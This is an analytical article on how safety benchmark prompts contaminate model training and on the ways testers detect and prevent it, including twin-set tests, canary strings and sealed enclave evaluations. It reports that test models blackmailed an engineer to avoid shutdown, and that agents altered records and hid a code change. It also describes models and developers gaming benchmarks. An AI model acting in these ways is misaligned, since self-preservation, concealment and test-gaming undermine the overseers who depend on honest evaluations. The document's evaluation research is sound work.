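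Safety test prompts also get into training through fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from examples of good behaviour. Researchers publish collections of harmful prompts for both training and testing, and these can overlap. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared one safety training set with three tests. The training set contained 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 from the unsafe part of XSTest. The study therefore reported BeaverTails results only for the prompts that didn't overlap. A developer who trained on the same set without checking for overlap would have had a contaminated score on BeaverTails and nearly clean scores on the other two.

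Paraphrases are harder to keep out. Developers often have a model write new training examples in the style of existing ones, and if test prompts are among the originals, the new examples repeat the same requests in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call the result soft contamination. They looked for training items that were worded differently from a test question but set the same task or supplied the idea needed to solve it. Olmo 3's data contained at least one such near-copy of every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP, and of 75.9% of those in another, CodeForces. Many of the near-copies were probably written independently of the benchmarks. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, which programmers often write functions to do.

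Testers can leak prompts themselves, because testing a closed model through the developer's interface sends the prompts to the developer. If the terms of use allow the developer to keep requests and train on them, testing one model may contaminate the next. A batch of harmful requests is also likely to trigger the developer's abuse detection, and a developer that used flagged requests to improve its safety training would be training on the test prompts. MLCommons submits its prompts through channels agreed with providers, mainly to avoid triggering that detection. This risk is plausible, but there is much less public evidence for this route than for the others.

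The last route is choosing a model version by its test score, which can bias the published score even though no test prompts enter the training data. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all of which would break the standard on 5% of requests in the long run, and runs each on the same 400 prompts. The standard error of each score is about 1.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 3% on average. A developer who picks that version and publishes its score reports a rate about two points too low.

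Choosing by score is a normal part of development. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying many variants of Anthropic's training data as one of the most important parts of their work. They compared the variants partly by their scores on a few test scenarios. This is a sensible way to find good training data, but it biases the winning variant's score on those scenarios in its favour, so the developer needs a different test to find out how good the variant is.

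### Learning the look of a test

A model must learn 400 different answers to memorise 400 mathematics problems, but a refusal is an acceptable response to nearly all of 400 harmful requests. The model can therefore score well on the harmful requests by learning to recognise the kind of prompt used in such tests, without learning which requests are harmful. Many test prompts are easy to recognise because they are short and blunt and name the harm outright.

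Two models can then get the same score on a benchmark for different reasons:

| Request | Model that has learned the rule | Model that has learned the look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, worded like a test prompt | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, worded as a real user might put it | Refuses | May comply |
| Harmless, worded like a test prompt | Helps | May refuse |
| Harmless, worded in an ordinary way | Helps | Helps |

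A benchmark made up entirely of blunt harmful requests covers only the first row, where the two models behave alike. The third row is one more reason to publish the over-refusal rate next to the violation rate. (This problem differs from evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that someone is testing it and may behave differently as a result.)

Examples of correct behaviour don't determine which rule a model learns from them. Anthropic showed this in a toy experiment. Its researchers trained models on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, then fine-tuned all the models on identical examples of those preferences. The models expressed different values on unrelated subjects such as art and transport, and each model's values matched the documents it was trained on.

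Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem with scenarios that tempt an agent to do something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resists a very similar temptation. The share of test runs with misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the share fell to about 3%.

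### When training on test prompts is legitimate

There is a good argument that much of this isn't cheating. People want models to refuse to help build bombs, the obvious way to teach this is with examples, and published benchmarks are a convenient source of them. If the model then refuses requests it has never seen, the training has made it safer. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on the kind of prompt in the test when the problem is narrow, such as a weakness to one jailbreak.

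The argument depends on the training generalising, and the evidence for that is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test to about 1% by training on a larger set of scenarios resembling it, about 85 million tokens. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that used other situations. They then tried training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations looked nothing like the test, yet the model trained on them did about as well on the test and better in the audit.

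Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on test-like scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that this training caused the difference.

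Training on material unlike the test doesn't guarantee good results either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training models on extra documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents affected behaviour in situations similar to those they described, but had less effect in less similar ones. In tests of agents, the models were indistinguishable from one trained without the documents.

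Training on a benchmark can therefore make a model safer and still spoil the benchmark as a test of that model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training against a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. A developer who believes that its training generalises should be able to show this on prompts it did not train on, and should say when a published score comes from prompts used in training.

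Outsiders usually can't check whether test prompts got into training. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) wrote that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. This is a concern about missing evidence, not a measurement, though some signs suggest it is justified. After developers had made progress on the original blackmail test, Anthropic looked for failures in new simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. However, the new scenarios may just be harder, so these failures don't show that anyone gamed the original test.

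### How much it raises scores

The clearest measurements come from capability benchmarks, because researchers can contaminate a small model on purpose and measure how its scores change. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different sets of reasoning examples. One set had 15,000 clean examples. Another had 13,735 examples, made up of 10,000 clean ones and three copies of every question from six mathematics and science benchmarks. The model averaged 42.5% on the six benchmarks after the clean training and 53.3% after the contaminated training. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the contaminated model scored 44.5%, compared with 37.5% for a model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

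The gains varied widely. On the mathematics competition AIME 2025, the score nearly doubled, from 21.7% to 40.0%, but on another competition, AMC 2023, it stayed at 77.5%. More than a quarter of the training examples came from the tests, a much larger share than an accidental leak would usually contribute.

A smaller amount of contamination can still raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in Olmo 3's data were near-copies of benchmark questions. They then fine-tuned three models on data that contained paraphrased questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at that rate. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that the models had not seen in any form. The data they searched had no natural near-copies of MuSR questions, so the experiment shows what contamination at that rate could do but doesn't show that it affected Olmo 3.

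The effect of contamination on scores can reappear during later training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared clean and contaminated models on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The contaminated models had almost no advantage right after pre-training, but the advantage returned after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, some of the benefit carried over to other tests of the same skill. Finding no sign of contamination in an early version of a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the released version's scores are unaffected.

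Evidence about safety benchmarks is weaker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chatbot, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All nine models with published figures for both sets did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% correct to 33.8%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

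Part of this drop has nothing to do with contamination, because the two sets contain different mixtures. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would get about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young's published totals make it possible to work out approximate figures for the harmful prompts alone:

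| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(The last two columns are ranges because the totals don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.) LlamaGuard's 26-point drop almost disappears. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain very large, so these two really were much worse at spotting the new attacks.

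This still doesn't prove that the two guardrails had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts used a different kind of attack, which placed the harmful request in a plausible professional setting such as a security audit. They might have got past even a guardrail that had not been trained on any benchmark. Young acknowledges this, and also that the new prompts may favour attacks their author expected to succeed. The results are consistent with a guardrail that has learned what public prompts look like, but showing this would require new prompts of the same type as the public ones.

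### Searching the training data

The simplest way to find contamination is to search the training data for the test prompts. The developer's software splits each prompt into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and removes any training document that contains one of them. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matching 50-character strings instead. Both methods take little compute and catch exact copies.

Checks for matching runs of words rarely catch paraphrases. Suppose a test prompt asks for a text message that tricks a pensioner into giving up her bank details, and a training example asks for an SMS that gets an elderly woman to share her account number. The requests are the same, but no run of words would match. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published screening methods to near-copies they had confirmed. The best single method removed 6.5% of the near-copies for CodeForces and less than 0.3%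 of those for MBPP. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

They found the near-copies by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and having a language model examine the closest matches. This works much better but takes far more computation. Processing 260 gigabytes of text, only 1% of the pre-training data, took about two days on eight powerful chips. The language model also missed 17% to 30% of the pairs in which a person judged that the test question was part of a larger training task.

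Most developers don't publish their training data, which is the greater obstacle for outside testers. Testers have to take the developer's word that it searched the data for test prompts, and should at least ask which method it used and what it removed.

A canary string is a long, random string of characters that a benchmark's creators put in every file to make the search easier. Developers can then delete any document that contains it. A tester can also ask the model to complete the string. A correct completion is too unlikely to be chance, so the model must have been exposed to the string somewhere.

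But the string protects only the documents that contain it. Someone who copies the prompts into a spreadsheet or a forum post may leave it out, and a model that paraphrases them almost certainly will. A model may therefore have been trained on the prompts even if testers can't get it to produce the string. Producing the string isn't conclusive evidence of contamination either, because the training data may have included an article about canary strings but not the prompts.

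### What the model can reproduce

If the training data is secret, a tester can try to get test material out of the model. OpenAI did this in February 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Its report, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), describes how GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the correct fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much new detail each response contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of the answer to the model in cases where the evidence of contamination looked strong.

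All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone. The GPT-5.2 example is less convincing because the question included a hint that nearly described the fix. The audit doesn't report how many tasks the models could do this for, or how much it raised their scores.

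The models may have learned the fixes from the software projects rather than from the benchmark, which would affect the score in the same way. SWE-bench takes its tasks from popular open-source projects, which model developers also use as training data.

The audit also found faulty tasks that can give contaminated models an advantage. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A model can pass such a test only if it remembers the original fix or guesses correctly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it mentioned a detail from the project's later release notes.

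OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which its questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. That advice is no longer reliable. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI has since audited it similarly for faulty tasks.

This kind of questioning is less useful for harmful prompts. A model trained to refuse may refuse to recite them, and a tester can't distinguish that from not knowing them. There is often no distinctive answer to recover either, because most refusals are alike. A tester could give the first half of each prompt and see whether the model completes it, but a model that has learned only the general look of the prompts would also pass.

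### Likelihood tests and why reasoning training defeats them

A language model assigns a probability to every token, given the tokens before it. Text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities than other text of the same kind. The usual measure is the loss:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t, given the earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens, and a low loss means that the model predicted the text well. A membership test compares the loss on possibly leaked items with the loss on similar items that can't have been in the training data. One variant, Min-K%, averages over only the least likely tokens, because an unseen text usually contains a few that the model predicts badly. Another, LiRA, also compares the result with a reference model's, so that simple sentences aren't mistaken for leaked ones.

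Researchers rate these tests by AUROC, which is the probability that a test ranks a random leaked item above a random unseen one. A perfect test gets 100% and guessing gets 50%. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data plus half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, and checked whether the tests could tell the two halves apart. They then gave the model clean reinforcement learning of the kind that developers use to teach reasoning:

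| Membership test | Before reinforcement learning | After 64 steps | After 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89% | 80% | 72% |
| Min-K% | 75% | 61% | 51% |
| Loss | 75% | 61% | 51% |

After 156 steps, a very short run by commercial standards, two of the three tests were no better than guessing. The model had retained what it learned, and still scored about 5 points higher on average than a clean model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues traced the tests' failure to clipping, a common feature of these algorithms that limits how far unusual responses can change the model. With clipping switched off, the loss test worked almost as well as before.

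Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions, one model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet LiRA reached only about 59% across the models. The training also made the unseen half of the questions less surprising, by a similar amount. The model seemed to have learned how to solve that type of problem instead of memorising particular solutions, so the detection methods had little difference to measure.

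The tests worked better on general-knowledge questions, which need less reasoning, and the loss test still reached 76% on one model. Nobody in this study tried the tests on safety prompts. Refusals are short, which may help, but they also resemble one another, so a high probability for a refusal is weak evidence that the model has seen the prompt. The tester would probably have to measure the probability of the prompt itself, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

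### A twin-set test

The remaining method needs only ordinary access to the model. For each public prompt, the tester writes a new one with the same kind of harm and user and about the same length, but with different details and wording. If the model does much better on the public prompts than on the new ones, it may have learned from the public prompts.

Suppose a model breaks the standard on 2% of 1,000 public prompts and 5% of 1,000 fresh ones. The standard error of the gap between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with n prompts each is:

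√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The standard error of the difference is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.82 percentage points, so the gap of 3 points is about 3.7 standard errors. If the two rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

So the gap is real, but it could mean either that the model learned from the public prompts or that the fresh prompts are harder. Fresh prompts written today may use newer slang or make subtler requests than the originals. The tester can check this with a control model that predates the benchmark and so can't have learned from it. The tester must run the control on both sets of prompts with the same set-up and judge.

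| | Public prompts | Fresh prompts | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 0.8 |
| Control model | 6% | 7% | 1 point | 1.1 |
| Difference between the gaps | | | 2 points | 1.4 |

The last standard error is √(0.82² + 1.10²), or about 1.4 points. The difference of 2 points is about 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so the result is inconclusive. The first calculation gave a z of 3.7, which looked like strong evidence of contamination, but it assumed the two sets were equally hard.

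The tester can get a clearer answer by using more prompts or more control models. With the same rates, the difference would reach two standard errors at about 1,900 prompts per set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the tester would need about 3,700 per set. Adding control models doesn't require any new prompts. If four controls had the same rates and failed independently of one another, the standard error would fall to about 1.0.

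Both models answered the same prompts, so the tester should also compare their verdicts prompt by prompt, as in the GSM8K comparison. Suppose the control also failed on 12 of the 20 public prompts that the model failed, and on 30 of the 50 fresh ones. The standard error then falls to about 1.1 points, and the difference is 1.9 standard errors, still just below the usual threshold for significance.

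The result also depends on how the tester compares the gaps. Subtracting one from the other is based on the assumption that harder prompts add the same number of points to every model's violation rate. Harder prompts might instead multiply every rate by the same factor, which is the assumption behind comparisons through a reference model. The model's rate is 2.5 times as high on the fresh prompts and the control's is 1.17 times as high, so the first ratio is about 2.1 times the second, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.9. By that measure, the result would be statistically significant. The tester should choose the measure before seeing the results, ideally after checking on several old models which assumption fits better. A finding that depends on this choice is too weak to support an accusation against a developer, but it is a good reason to run a larger test.

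Even a significant difference wouldn't show how the contamination happened. A developer who tested 20 versions of a model on the public prompts and picked the one with the best score would also produce a gap, because the luck in that score wouldn't carry over to the fresh prompts. The difference would still be evidence that the public score is too low, which is usually what readers need to know.

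Equal scores on the public prompts and their twins are harder to interpret. Twins resemble the public prompts by design, so a model that has learned what the benchmark looks like may handle both equally well. Spiesberger and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR questions. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half, so comparing the two would not have revealed the inflation. On ZebraLogic, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, so a comparison would have revealed less than half of the inflation.

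For a safety benchmark, the tester can add a third set of prompts that cover the same harms in a different form, such as longer conversations or requests set in an office. If the model does well on the public prompts and their twins but much worse on the third set, and the control models show no such drop, it has probably learned to recognize the form of the benchmark's prompts. The control models matter even more here than with the twins, because prompts in a new form are more likely to differ in difficulty, as Young's did. A set of harmless requests worded like the public prompts would also help, since a model that refuses many of them is probably reacting to the wording.

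## Keeping test prompts unseen

A tester who finds that a model has learned from public prompts can't repair the score and has to test again with prompts the model hasn't seen. Testers have six main ways to keep such prompts out of training, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Safeguard | Whom the tester has to trust | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Request not to train on the prompts | Every developer, and everyone who copies the prompts | Everything, if a developer ignores the request or overlooks a copy |
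| Canary string | Developers to search for it, and copiers to keep it | Paraphrases, and copies without the string |
| Hidden set | Whoever holds the prompts, and every developer whose closed model has answered them | Any prompt sent through a developer's interface |
| No-logging agreement | The developer's staff and systems | Prompts that the developer stores by mistake or in breach of the agreement |
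| New prompts for each test | The people or the model that wrote them | Nothing before the first use, but any prompt sent to a developer after that |
| Sealed computation | The chip makers, the cloud company and the authors of the software | The scores, and the general style of the benchmark |

### Requests, canary strings and hidden sets

MLCommons asks developers not to train on AILuminate's practice prompts, because the practice set would then no longer predict a model's result on the hidden set, but nothing forces them to comply. MLCommons also offers an offline practice test that developers can run repeatedly while adjusting a model in-house, so a developer can honour the request and still pick the version that does best on the practice prompts. A canary string makes it easier for honest developers to find test prompts in their training data, but it doesn't stop a dishonest developer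 from training on them.

A hidden set doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill as long as the developer never receives the prompts. With an open model, the tester can ensure this by downloading the weights and running the test on its own machines. With a closed model, every prompt goes to the developer in plain text, so a hidden set may be secret from the public but not from the company being tested. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with the SAT, the American university entrance test. Students remember few of the questions, whereas a developer's server can record every prompt exactly.

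It also matters who holds the prompts. MLCommons holds AILuminate's official prompts itself and gives developers a grade report without listing individual failures. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that Kaggle, a data-science platform, keeps the secret part of Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark for factual accuracy and runs the tests. But Google owns Kaggle, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in the rankings. This isn't evidence of cheating, though a custodian with no stake in the result would be easier to trust. Scale AI runs leaderboards with undisclosed questions and excludes models that may have seen them in earlier tests. It also sells training data to developers, and that data may resemble its tests even if no question leaks.

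Organisers who have both a public and a hidden set can easily check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the two. MLCommons balanced its practice and hidden sets so that a model should score about the same on both, so the comparison needs no control model. Suppose a model breaks the standard on 2% of the 12,000 practice prompts and 3% of the 12,000 hidden ones. The standard error of the gap is about 0.2 percentage points, so a gap of 1 point is strong evidence that the practice result understates how often the model breaks the standard. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence against contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a reasoning benchmark, its score rose just as much on the other half.

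### No-logging agreements and new prompts

Under a no-logging agreement, the developer promises not to store the tester's prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, accept that such agreements have long kept prompts confidential, but point out that a mistake could still lead to the prompts being used in later training. The tester has no way to confirm that the developer's servers kept nothing. The tester should also check what the developer has promised, because the agreements that MLCommons describes give it permission to submit harmful prompts, which isn't a promise to delete them.

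A prompt written after the developer has finished the model can't have influenced that model. For a single test, new prompts are therefore safer than an agreement, because they work even if the developer is dishonest. New prompts can give very different results from old ones. In an informal check that Truong and colleagues cite, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 on the website Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones.

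Test prompts are no longer unseen once the tester sends them to a developer, and writing thousands of new ones for every model is expensive. Some benchmarks generate prompts automatically by filling in templates or adding random variations. Each model then gets different prompts, so the tester needs a reference model or shared anchor prompts to compare the results. A template that changes only the victim's name or the type of poison keeps producing the same basic request, and a developer who has seen enough examples can train on the pattern. If a commercial model writes the prompts, its developer may receive them before the test begins.

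### The double-blind pilot

Sealed computation lets a tester put prompts to a closed model without showing them to the developer. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, the non-profit OpenMined, and AVERI, which works on independent audits of AI companies. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest in a family that was already more than a year old.

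OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests, one run by AVERI and one by the Singapore institute. AVERI's prompts came from an AILuminate reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

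The tests used a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of all the software in the enclave. A hash is a short string calculated from the software, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificates.

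Enclaves normally protect a customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind test also has to protect two users of the same machine from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a short program, check that the enclave is running it, and each enter their net worth. The program outputs who is richer and then deletes both figures.

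A model test is harder because the developer and the tester may also want to hide some of their code. They can black out parts of it, provided that those parts use only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers is acceptable, for example, because it can't send anything out of the enclave. OpenMined's software, PySyft, manages the exchange in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the prompts and any code for analysing the responses.
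2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hash and compares it with the hash of the software it expects. If the two differ, it sends nothing.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy model or dummy prompts, so that the other can write code that fits.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its partly blacked-out code through an encrypted connection.
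6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the output to whichever side they agreed on. When the enclave shuts down, it destroys the key to its memory.

In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and responses, and its own staff did the grading. A tester can easily lose the benefit of an enclave during grading, because sending the prompts and responses to another company's judge model discloses the prompts to that company.

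### Results, costs and limits

The pilot showed that the procedure can work with a commercial model and secret prompts. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute had tried an earlier version, but only with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. The partners in the new pilot published no safety score for Gemini. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with a qualitative assessment and some small-scale figures. Outsiders therefore can't compare the model's results on the sealed prompts with its results on AILuminate's public ones, and a drop on the sealed prompts would have been the most useful evidence of contamination.

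Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 tests of its own chips. They say the main obstacle is legal agreements and code review. AVERI took no payment for its work, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

The technical report does not fully support the claim by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted code it couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

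An enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but AVERI still had to trust it not to. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with a verification service that the tester chooses, would reduce that dependence.

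The pilot also needed only one graphics processor, but the largest models run on many. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as the next step. Demand for such methods may grow, because an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from January 2028.

### What sealed prompts still give away

Sealing hides the text of the prompts but doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. A developer can use AILuminate's public rules and practice prompts to write thousands of requests in the same style, either deliberately or as part of ordinary safety training. The model may then do well on the sealed prompts because it has learned that style, and only sealed prompts in a different form would reveal this.

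Developers can also use scores to learn what is in a hidden set. Suppose a developer submits two versions of a model that behave identically, except that one refuses every question about medicines. On 1,000 hidden prompts, the violation rate is 5.0% for the ordinary version and 4.2% for the other. The developer now knows that the set contains at least eight prompts about medicines that the ordinary version handles badly, and can train the next version on that subject. Reporting a grade instead of an exact rate, as MLCommons does, hides most differences of this size.

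### Submitting many versions and publishing the best

A developer can benefit from repeated tests without learning anything about the prompts. Suppose it submits 27 versions of a model, all with a true violation rate of 5%, to a test with 1,000 hidden prompts, and publishes only the lowest result. Each result has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the published rate will be about 3.6% on average, roughly two standard errors below the true rate.

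Versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the lowest result would be about 4.3%. A larger test also reduces the effect. With 12,000 prompts, the lowest result would be about 4.6% for independent errors and 4.8% for correlated ones. AILuminate's overall score is therefore harder to inflate in this way than its category scores, which each depend on 1,000 prompts.

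The number 27 comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. The leaderboard's constant supply of new questions makes memorisation less useful, but it doesn't stop a company from picking its luckiest result. Truong and colleagues also report that leading companies' closed models appeared in more comparisons than open models and stayed on the leaderboard longer.

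Small advantages can decide which model ranks first on such a leaderboard. Messing cites a finding that removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. Using data from the same leaderboard, Messing estimates that designing automatic judging around total evaluation error would cut the possible range of gaming by about 43%. Chatbot Arena measures user preferences, so these findings don't show how often developers game safety benchmarks.

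Organisers can limit the practice by requiring developers to register each submission in advance and by publishing all the results. If developers won't agree, the organisers can retest the best-scoring version on a second hidden set. In the example, its expected score would return to 5%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its index of model capabilities, another public leaderboard, to include a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open models fell by tens of percent on the index overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. Their developers may have trained them on the old public tasks. But the revision was the most radical in the index's history, and the new tasks may suit expensive American models better, so the fall alone is weak evidence of contamination.

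### Replacing prompts that no longer work

Even a well-kept hidden set becomes less useful as prompts leak or models improve. BenchRisk, a framework that MLCommons describes as independent, assesses benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail. Among 26 AI benchmarks, the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100. AILuminate, MLCommons's own benchmark, scored 75 and had the highest overall score. MLCommons reported these figures while promoting AILuminate, so they deserve some caution, though it acknowledges that AILuminate will also degrade.

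MLCommons announced its remedy, the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, in April 2026. Under this plan, MLCommons will keep prompts in reserve and bring them in when the active ones stop working, instead of following a fixed calendar. It will use item response theory to measure how well each prompt still separates safer models from less safe ones. It could retire a prompt that no longer separates models because they all respond safely, or one that adds little because its results closely track another prompt's.

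Each time prompts enter or leave the set, MLCommons will recalculate how well it covers the 12 hazard categories, how difficulty is distributed and how varied the language is. If a category has too few prompts, the next group of writers will be told to write more for it. Every prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and how, and why MLCommons included it. People will review cases that the automatic evaluator can't judge confidently, and MLCommons will report how much of the set has been checked by qualified reviewers.

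It is sensible to retire prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between models, but those measurements don't reveal whether the prompts leaked or the models became safer. Retiring such prompts also makes the test harder. Suppose a model fails 30 of 1,000 prompts, a violation rate of 3%, and MLCommons replaces 300 that every model passes. If the model fails 18 of the new ones, its rate rises to 4.8% although the model hasn't changed. MLCommons ties each official score to a release of the benchmark, and readers shouldn't compare scores from different releases unless MLCommons has run the same reference models on both.

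The plan also changes who sees the prompts. Contractors wrote the first version, but MLCommons now wants to include its own staff, volunteers from member organisations, vetted members of the public and hired specialists. More writers should produce more varied prompts, but each of them could leak some, and employees of AI companies already help to develop the benchmark. The provenance records may help, because if a model does unusually well on one contributor's prompts, MLCommons can check whether that person's work has leaked. MLCommons is building the first parts of the system during 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

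### Secrecy against scrutiny

Keeping prompts private also makes it harder for outsiders to find their flaws. OpenAI could find flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, but outsiders can't inspect AILuminate's official prompts. A developer who disputes an official grade can't see which responses failed. Outsiders can't inspect the evaluator that judges responses either, because MLCommons keeps it and its training data private.

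Truong and colleagues describe two opposing positions, full openness and full secrecy. Supporters of openness argue that any hidden part of a benchmark can conceal bias and favours people with privileged access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new material. Supporters of secrecy think that models can memorise almost anything and that an uncontaminated score is worth more than one that outsiders can reproduce. Private benchmarks create conflicts of interest if the same organisation writes the test, runs it and sells advice to the companies it tests.

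One proposal is to keep a benchmark's prompts, answer keys, judging rule and scoring formula secret, but publish what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT's organisers similarly keep the questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. A similar study of a safety benchmark would need to compare its scores with an outcome such as the rate of harmful responses in real use, and usually only the developer has the data to measure that.

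This proposal, though, hides too much for comparing safety scores. Readers need to know the judging rule and the formula, because either can change which model looks safer. The proposal hides them because developers can optimise for a known rule, and judges have exploitable weaknesses, such as a bias towards responses that apologise. It would be better to publish the written standard and the formula, keep the judge private, and let outsiders check its verdicts by submitting responses they have labelled themselves.

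Organisers can also publish the rules but leave developers uncertain about how each measure will be weighted. Truong and colleagues cite economists who studied a scheme in which the organiser announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random. This encourages participants to work on every measure, not just those that count most. The scheme can do better than any fully transparent one if participants dislike risk and know more than the organiser about which measures they find easy. A safety benchmark could choose the weights for its hazard categories this way, as long as it used the same weights for every model in the comparison.

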